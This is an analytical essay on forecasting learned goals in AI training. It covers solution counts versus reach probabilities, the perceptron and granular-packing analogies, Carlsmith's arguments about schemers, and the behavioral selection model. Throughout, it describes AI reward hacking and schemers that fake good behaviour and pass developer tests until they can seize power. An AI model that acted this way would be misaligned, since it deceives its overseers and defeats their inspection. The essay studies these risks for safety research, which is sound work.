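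One of the four behaviours was reward hacking, which here means writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, in which reward hacking learned under one prompt persisted under prompts that forbade it. In Zhao and colleagues' own reinforcement-learning experiment, a KL penalty that preserved the default persona cut reward hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the model kept its gains in accuracy.

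### One architecture, many outcomes

A forecast based only on the architecture would be the same for every prompt, dataset and stopping point, so it would miss most of these differences. The architecture still matters because it helps determine which rules are simple for a network to represent. But pretraining has already shaped a language model's weights before fine-tuning begins, and a volume measured under the original random distribution wouldn't reflect that.

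Changing the training data can steer even a partly trained model. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes a small experiment that continued the pretraining of one OLMo3-32B checkpoint on three selections of data. On a test of number sequences, the model trained on randomly chosen data kept switching between matching surface patterns and applying the underlying rule. When the data was selected for either behaviour, the model settled into that behaviour.

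Earlier fine-tuning can also affect how far a behaviour learned later spreads to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to answer under a playful prompt as it did under the default one, using ordinary web text that contained no reward hacking. They then trained it to hack rewards. The model hacked rewards about as often under other prompts as under the training prompt, whereas without the first stage, reward hacking was 18.5 percentage points more common under the training prompt.

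## From solution volumes to forecasts of learned goals

The volume of a set of solutions doesn't depend on the learning rate, the order of the data or when training stops, but all three affect which solution training reaches. A forecast of learned goals can account for them by using the reach probability, the chance that a given training procedure ends at a given solution.

### Adding up reach probabilities

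On a real computer, a network's weights can take only finitely many values, so it has finitely many solutions. We can sort them into classes by the goal that each one gives the model. A training run ends at a single setting of the weights, so the probability that it produces a given class is the sum of the reach probabilities of the solutions in that class. This sum is the number of solutions times their average reach probability. In logarithms to base 2,

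log₂ P(class) = log₂(number of solutions) + log₂(average reach probability).

The first term is the entropy of the class in bits. For continuous weights, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* gives the same formula with volume in place of the number and mean density in place of the average reach probability.

Suppose, with invented figures, that every run ends in one of two classes.

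| | Larger class | Smaller class |
|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions | 2^300 | 2^200 |
| Average reach probability | 2^−320 | About 2^−200 |
| Share of all solutions | Nearly 1 | About 2^−100 |
| Probability that training produces it | 2^−20, or about one in a million | Nearly 1 |

Someone who counted these solutions correctly but assumed a uniform draw would give odds of 2^100 to 1 in favor of the larger class, and would be wrong in all but about one run in a million.

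The calculation is the same whichever class of solutions is misaligned. When training usually reaches the smaller class, counting solutions overestimates the risk of misalignment if that class is aligned and underestimates it if that class is misaligned. Correcting for the probability that training reaches each class can therefore raise or lower the estimated risk.

The result is very sensitive to errors in the exponents. If the average reach probability in the larger class were 2^−301 instead of 2^−320, a 6% difference in the exponent, that class would get half of the runs instead of almost none.

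We also can't estimate the average reach probability from typical solutions. Suppose 2^100 members of the larger class each have a reach probability of 2^−101, and the rest have zero. Half of the training runs still end in that class, but a solution drawn from it at random would almost certainly be one that training never reaches. The binary perceptron resembles this case, since stable algorithms that succeed reliably end almost exclusively at rare solutions.

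Reach probabilities stop mattering if a network has only one low-loss region, because every run that fits the data must end there. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) predicts essentially one such region, apart from reorderings of the neurons, for networks of a particular depth and the smallest workable width. Wider networks have several, and the paper points out that a region with vanishing volume can still attract a large fraction of runs.

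### The volume of starting points

If we fix the data and the batch order, each starting point leads to one endpoint. The probability of a class then equals the volume of the starting points that end in it, measured under the distribution of starting weights. If the batch order is random, we average this volume over the possible orders.

This volume can differ from the volume of the class even when there is only one weight. Let the weight start anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability. The loss is zero in a wide valley from 1 to 3 and a narrow valley from 8 to 8.5, with a single peak between them at 4. The wide valley contains 80% of the solutions, so Guess and Check would end there 80% of the time. Gradient descent with small steps moves downhill, so it ends in the wide valley only if it starts below 4, which happens 40% of the time.

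Physicists have measured such volumes for piles of grains. In the late 1980s, Edwards and Oakeshott proposed that all stable packings of a fixed number of particles in a fixed space are equally probable, which amounts to a strict counting argument about grains. According to *When you can't count, sample! Computable entropies beyond equilibrium from basin volumes* (2022), researchers long thought they could not test this directly, because a test seemed to require listing every packing.

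*Numerical test of the Edwards conjecture* (2016) reports a test that does not require listing every packing. Its simulation lowers the energy of 64 disks until they settle, and the chance of reaching a packing is proportional to the volume of starting arrangements that lead to it. These volumes varied widely when the disks were tightly packed and became equal only as the density fell to the point where the disks just jam. *Edwards Statistical Mechanics for Jammed Granular Matter* (2016) adds that packings with the same pressure were equally probable at every density in the study. Counting each packing once therefore gives the right forecast under some conditions, but the physicists had to measure the volumes to identify those conditions.

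The sets of starting points that lead to each outcome are harder to measure for neural networks, partly because their shapes may be extremely intricate. Ly and Gong (2025), in *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*, trained a network with four weights on eight data points, using gradient descent with a large step size. In most runs, the two hidden neurons ended up either identical or exact opposites. Starting points for the two outcomes were mixed at every scale Ly and Gong examined. The probability that a change of size ε in the starting weights alters the outcome was proportional to ε^0.08, so halving this probability requires making ε nearly 6,000 times smaller.

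Ly and Gong also trained about 500,000 deep networks. In their main example, an image classifier, the probability of a different outcome hardly changed as ε shrank by ten orders of magnitude. They distinguished outcomes by which neurons had stopped contributing to the output. Nobody has done the same experiment with goals. If goals behave similarly, we can't find the volume of starting points that lead to a goal by measuring how far the region extends around one of them, because there may be no solid region there.

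We can still estimate the volume by training many times. If half of all starting points lead to a goal, 100 independent runs estimate that share to within about five percentage points, however intricate the boundary. But for a language model, each run would include pretraining, and repeating that 100 times is far too expensive. Fine-tuning one pretrained model repeatedly is cheaper, but the results describe only that starting point.

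*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) points out that very different motivations can produce identical behaviour in training. Even a thousand training runs therefore wouldn't reveal how often training produces a schemer, unless someone also had a test that detects schemers.

### A map of training near one starting point

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* suggests calculating the volume of starting points with the training Jacobian. Belrose and Scherlis (2024), in *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian*, define this as the matrix J of derivatives of the final weights with respect to the starting weights. If T(θ) is the result of training from θ, then near a starting point θ₀

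T(θ) ≈ T(θ₀) + J(θ − θ₀).

Training therefore turns a tiny ball of starting points into an ellipsoid. The singular values of J are the factors by which training stretches or shrinks the ball along the ellipsoid's axes, and their product is the factor by which its volume changes. For example, singular values of 100, 1 and 0.1 multiply the volume by 10, so a region around the trained network corresponds to a region of starting points with a tenth of its volume. In principle, one could measure the local volume around a trained network and divide it by the product of the singular values to get the corresponding volume of starting points.

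Belrose and Scherlis calculated the whole matrix for a digit classifier with 4810 weights. About 3000 singular values were very close to 1, so training barely changed differences in the starting weights along those directions. About 500 were above 1, some by orders of magnitude, so training magnified small differences along those directions. It shrank differences along about 750 other directions.

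The approximation is least accurate along the most strongly stretched directions, which matter most. Along a typical direction, with a singular value near 1, it held even for changes of size 1000, but along the most stretched direction it broke down once changes reached a size somewhere between 0.1 and 1. The matrix also describes only the region around one starting point, and the starting points that lead to a goal may be scattered across parameter space. It is also hard to compute. For a network with 61,706 weights, the matrix has 3.8 billion entries, and finding its singular values took hundreds of CPU-days. For a model with a trillion weights, it would have 10^24 entries.

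Changing the trained weights along the roughly 3000 directions that training had left unaltered had almost no effect on the network's output for ordinary test images. For images of white noise, which lie outside the training data, these changes had about as much effect as changes along other directions. The network's response to noise therefore depends partly on starting values that training did not alter. Volume under the starting distribution is the right guide to that part of its behaviour, as it was for the toy network whose starting weights already fit the data.

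A language model would represent a chance to take over, unlike white noise, with concepts it had learned from ordinary text. Training changes the weights that implement those concepts, so it would be a stretch to conclude that training leaves goals untouched in the same way.

### How far the perceptron analogy goes

Unlike a network with goals, the binary perceptron has random inputs, weights of ±1 and a single neuron, and its task is only to fit patterns.

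Random inputs constrain nearly every direction in parameter space, while structured inputs leave many directions free. When Belrose and Scherlis replaced their digits with white noise, few singular values were close to 1. Shuffling the labels of the real digits had much less effect, so the number of free directions seems to depend mainly on the structure of the inputs. This fits the results for perceptrons that learn from a teacher. Their labels follow a rule, but their inputs are random, and typical solutions are still isolated. Real data probably make isolation less common, although nobody has measured typical solutions in a language model.

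With continuous weights, isolation means something different, and rarity is less closely linked to robustness. In the spherical perceptron, the rare solutions that training finds can be either more robust or less robust than typical ones, so a forecaster would need to know which kind the algorithm tends to find.

It is unclear whether training is even stable in networks with many layers. The theorems on stable algorithms apply only if a slight change in the data hardly changes the output. Ly and Gong changed the starting weights and kept the data fixed, so their results don't settle whether training deep networks meets this condition. But a change in the data alters the weights from the first step onwards, and training may then magnify the difference. If training is unstable, the theorems don't limit which solutions it finds, and it could still find only rare ones.

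The difference in tasks matters most for forecasting goals. The training patterns alone determine whether a perceptron's solution is isolated, and isolation directly affects whether an algorithm can reach that solution. A goal, however, may affect behavior only in situations that training never includes. If both aligned and misaligned solutions occur in dense regions, knowing that training tends to reach such regions wouldn't tell us which goal it tends to produce. More data may not help either. The accuracy gap between random and trained solutions mostly shrank as datasets grew, but more examples of the same kind can't distinguish two goals that agree on all of them.

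Despite these differences, the perceptron is still a counterexample, because it proves that a correct count of solutions can give the wrong forecast for a broad class of algorithms. Perceptron training also tends to reach dense regions and avoid isolated solutions, but nobody has established that systems that learn goals are similar enough for the same to hold for them.

### Does generalising better mean having better goals?

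Solutions in dense regions of the perceptron predict a teacher's outputs better than typical solutions do. This is arguably good news about learned goals. Learning a goal from training data is a form of generalisation, so if the intended goal is the rule behind the data, an algorithm that recovers such rules more accurately should come closer to that goal. A schemer also has to behave well until it notices an opportunity and then switch, which might make its solution more fragile.

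However, dense regions do better in the perceptron because their solutions lie near the centre of the whole set and so tend to agree with the majority. If most solutions do something unintended in a situation outside the training data, a solution near the centre would probably do the same. In CoinRun, for example, if most well-performing policies go right when the coin is elsewhere, a central one will go right too. Preferring dense regions would then reinforce the unintended majority behaviour, which is the concern behind the counting argument.

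In the experiment on bad medical advice, the broadly misaligned solution tolerated noise better than the narrow one, and training returned to it. A robust solution is therefore not necessarily safe, and better accuracy in dense regions is weak evidence about goals unless we know which goal most solutions produce.

### Arguments from the path of training

Carlsmith also discusses arguments for expecting schemers that are based on the path SGD takes. In one story, a model happens to develop an ambitious long-term goal that goes along with good performance. Once the model has situational awareness (it understands what it is and how training works), the goal gives it a reason to scheme. Carlsmith considers this a real concern, but thinks the first step is one of the weaker parts of the story. Curiosity and a desire for power may be useful in many episodes without giving the model any reason to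 seek knowledge or power afterwards, and developers can penalise both traits before the model has situational awareness.

That precaution could fail in several ways. Developers might not think of every long-term goal that goes along with high reward. They also might not know when situational awareness begins, and a model pretrained on human text may be nearly situationally aware from the start. The goal could also form later, for instance as a capable model reflects on its aims.

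In Carlsmith's other story, the model gains situational awareness while it has a goal that earns less than the maximum reward. SGD then makes the easiest change that raises the reward to the maximum. So many long-term goals lead to scheming that one of them may be the maximum-reward goal nearest to the model's current one. The number of goals matters here because it affects how far SGD has to change the model, so the argument doesn't need to assume that SGD picks goals uniformly at random.

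Carlsmith explains this by returning to Bob's restaurants. If there are a hundred Chinese restaurants and ten Mexican ones within ten miles of Bob's house, the nearest is probably Chinese. If their locations are random and independent, the probability is 100/110, or 91%. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in one place, the probability falls to about 1/11, or 9%. Schemers' goals might cluster in the same way. If the model starts with a goal confined to the episode, reaching any schemer's goal requires extending it beyond the episode. If that change is difficult, the large number of such goals doesn't bring the nearest one much closer.

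SGD also moves in small steps, each following the slope of the reward. In Evan Hubinger's example, a model that wants gold coins during the episode comes to want them for all time. The resulting schemer might get more reward, but it isn't clear that a model with a slightly longer time horizon would, and if it wouldn't, SGD has no slope to follow. Carlsmith considers this a fairly strong objection, though he can't rule out a gradual route in a space with so many dimensions.

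Non-scheming goals may be nearby too, because earlier training has been pushing the model towards them. If the model wants round gold objects and the developers reward gold coins, a small correction is enough. Non-scheming goals have a larger advantage if the model's goal is spread over many habits and heuristics, since SGD would have to redirect all of them to make a schemer. Carlsmith still has substantive additional worry about schemers. In his stories, the reach probability depends on when a model learns about its own training, which a count of the final solutions leaves out.

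### The cost of scheming

The path matters less if SGD strongly favors one finished model over another. A schemer has to work out that performing well serves its goal and keep checking whether it is time to act. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to avoid getting caught. A model that wants what the developers reward doesn't have to do any of this.

Carlsmith roughly estimates the extra computation a model needs to decide to play along. Suppose the model has 1000 layers and performs at most about 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes ten of those steps, it uses about 0.1% of the computation. On a deliberately generous estimate, a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. He guesses that the extra computation outweighs this saving. But computation and parameters aren't interchangeable, and a model might do the reasoning in parallel with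 its other work or store the conclusion for later use.

Lack of interest in the task might be a further handicap. Carlsmith imagines two equally able people stacking bricks for a million years. One loves the work, while the other does it for a distant payment that he will spend on paperclips. The first would probably develop better habits and a better eye for the work. Carlsmith finds the comparison interesting but puts little weight on it.

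Whether such small increases in loss matter depends on how hard training optimises. Suppose training behaves like the Bayesian learner described earlier, which multiplies each setting's weight by e^(−nL) after n examples with average loss L. If extra reasoning raises a schemer's loss by 0.0001, about 693,000 examples would cancel a numerical advantage of 2^100. If training instead stops as soon as the loss is within 0.01 of the minimum, the same increase may have no effect. Carlsmith is accordingly more hopeful about training that puts heavy pressure on models to perform optimally, and more worried about training that settles on a schemer's goal early and gets stuck there.

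### Selection by behaviour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) combines these considerations in one framework. It treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence the model's actions. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions lead to reward. A pattern's fitness is how much its own actions help it keep its influence when developers deploy the model. The forecast depends on fitness and on an implicit prior, which covers everything else that affects how likely a pattern is.

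To compare motivations, they draw a graph of causes and effects. In their example, a coding model gets reward for passing tests and for a good score from another model that judges its work. Reward leads to influence in deployment. Three kinds of motivation can be maximally fit:

- Fitness-seekers want reward, or something else closely tied to keeping their influence.
- Schemers want something that influence would let them achieve later, such as more paperclips.
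- Kludges are mixtures of narrower motivations, such as passing tests and pleasing the judge, which together produce the behaviour that earns the most reward.

The intended motivation is missing from this list whenever the reward is flawed. For example, if some tests are wrong, a model that follows its instructions faithfully gets less reward than one that exploits the faulty tests. Reach probability can favour misaligned goals in this way. But training doesn't optimise behaviour perfectly, so a slightly less fit motivation can survive if the prior strongly favours it.

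Because the fittest motivations behave alike in training, their relative probability depends on the prior. Mallen and Shlegeris include in it a counting argument, which favours schemers over fitness-seekers, and a preference for fast reasoning, which favours fitness-seekers over schemers and perhaps kludges over both. They don't assign numbers to either.

They also extend the forecast beyond training, because developers inspect models before deploying them. Suppose that out of 100 trained models, 10 are schemers, 60 want reward and 30 have the intended motivation. The developers run a test that offers reward for openly harmful behaviour, and only 20% of the reward-seekers pass, compared with 90% of the others. That leaves 9 schemers, 12 reward-seekers and 27 models with the intended motivation. Inspection raises the intended share from 30% to 56%, but it also raises the schemers' share from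 10% to 19%.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that the framework may be of little use if each update depends heavily on what the model has already learned. For example, a model that gets caught cheating early may never try a subtler cheat that would have earned more reward. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* adds that the framework leaves out the effects of a model's own reflection, which might be the main source of its motivations.

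### What a count is worth when reach is unknown

Critics of counting arguments can cite the perceptron as a proved case in which the inference fails. Defenders can reply that the proof doesn't favour aligned goals, and that a forecaster who doesn't know the reach probabilities still has to form some expectation. The formula can be used to calculate how much a count should matter to that forecaster.

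Suppose there are 2^100 times as many schemers as other high-reward models. Let p be the average probability that training reaches a particular schemer, q the same average for the other high-reward models, and R = log2(p/q). Training is then more likely to produce a schemer than another high-reward model if 100 + R is positive. We can represent our uncertainty about R with a bell curve centred on zero.

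| Standard deviation of R (bits) | Probability that schemers are the likelier outcome |
|---|---|
| 10 | Practically 100% |
| 100 | 84% |
| 1000 | 54% |

The strict counting argument corresponds to an R known to be close to zero. A standard deviation of 1000 bits seems modest for a network with a trillion weights, since it is only a billionth of a bit per weight, but it is large enough that the count barely moves the forecast from even odds. This fits Carlsmith's description of his hazy argument as "centrally a move towards agnosticism". A count of weight settings could favour one side by far more than 100 bits, but nobody has made such a count.

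The overfitting parody suggests that the standard deviation should be much larger. In the addition example, functions with at most 50% accuracy outnumbered the rest by a factor of about 10^185,000,000, or more than 600 million bits. The trained networks generalised anyway, so differences in reach probability must have offset that entire factor. A defender of counting can cite Carlsmith's reply that a schemer would generalise too. Centring the curve on zero also assumes indifference between schemers and honest models. The extra reasoning that scheming requires would move the centre down, and a reward that schemers can exploit better than honest models would move it up.

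One critic, who had published two papers built on counting arguments, concludes that these arguments provide practically no evidence about scheming. In his view, anyone who raised their estimate of the probability of scheming because of them should undo that increase, which would make the estimate much lower.

Carlsmith thinks ignorance should worry us more than that. Suppose developers have a capable model that understands its situation and gets high reward because of something it wants. The most basic answer to why wanting that thing leads it to get high reward will be "we don't know". He calls this "not an acceptable answer", especially when so many dangerous goals would produce the same behaviour. A 50% chance, or even a much smaller one, that the model would try to seize power would be alarming.

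The critic and Carlsmith disagree partly because they are discussing different systems. The critic doubts that pretraining followed by light fine-tuning will produce a schemer, and explicitly sets aside models that developers train to act autonomously. Carlsmith's gut estimate of the chance of scheming is about 25%. It applies to models somewhat better than humans that already have coherent goals and situational awareness, after training on long real-world tasks. He thinks that shorter tasks, or adversarial training before the model gains situational awareness, could lower the chance.
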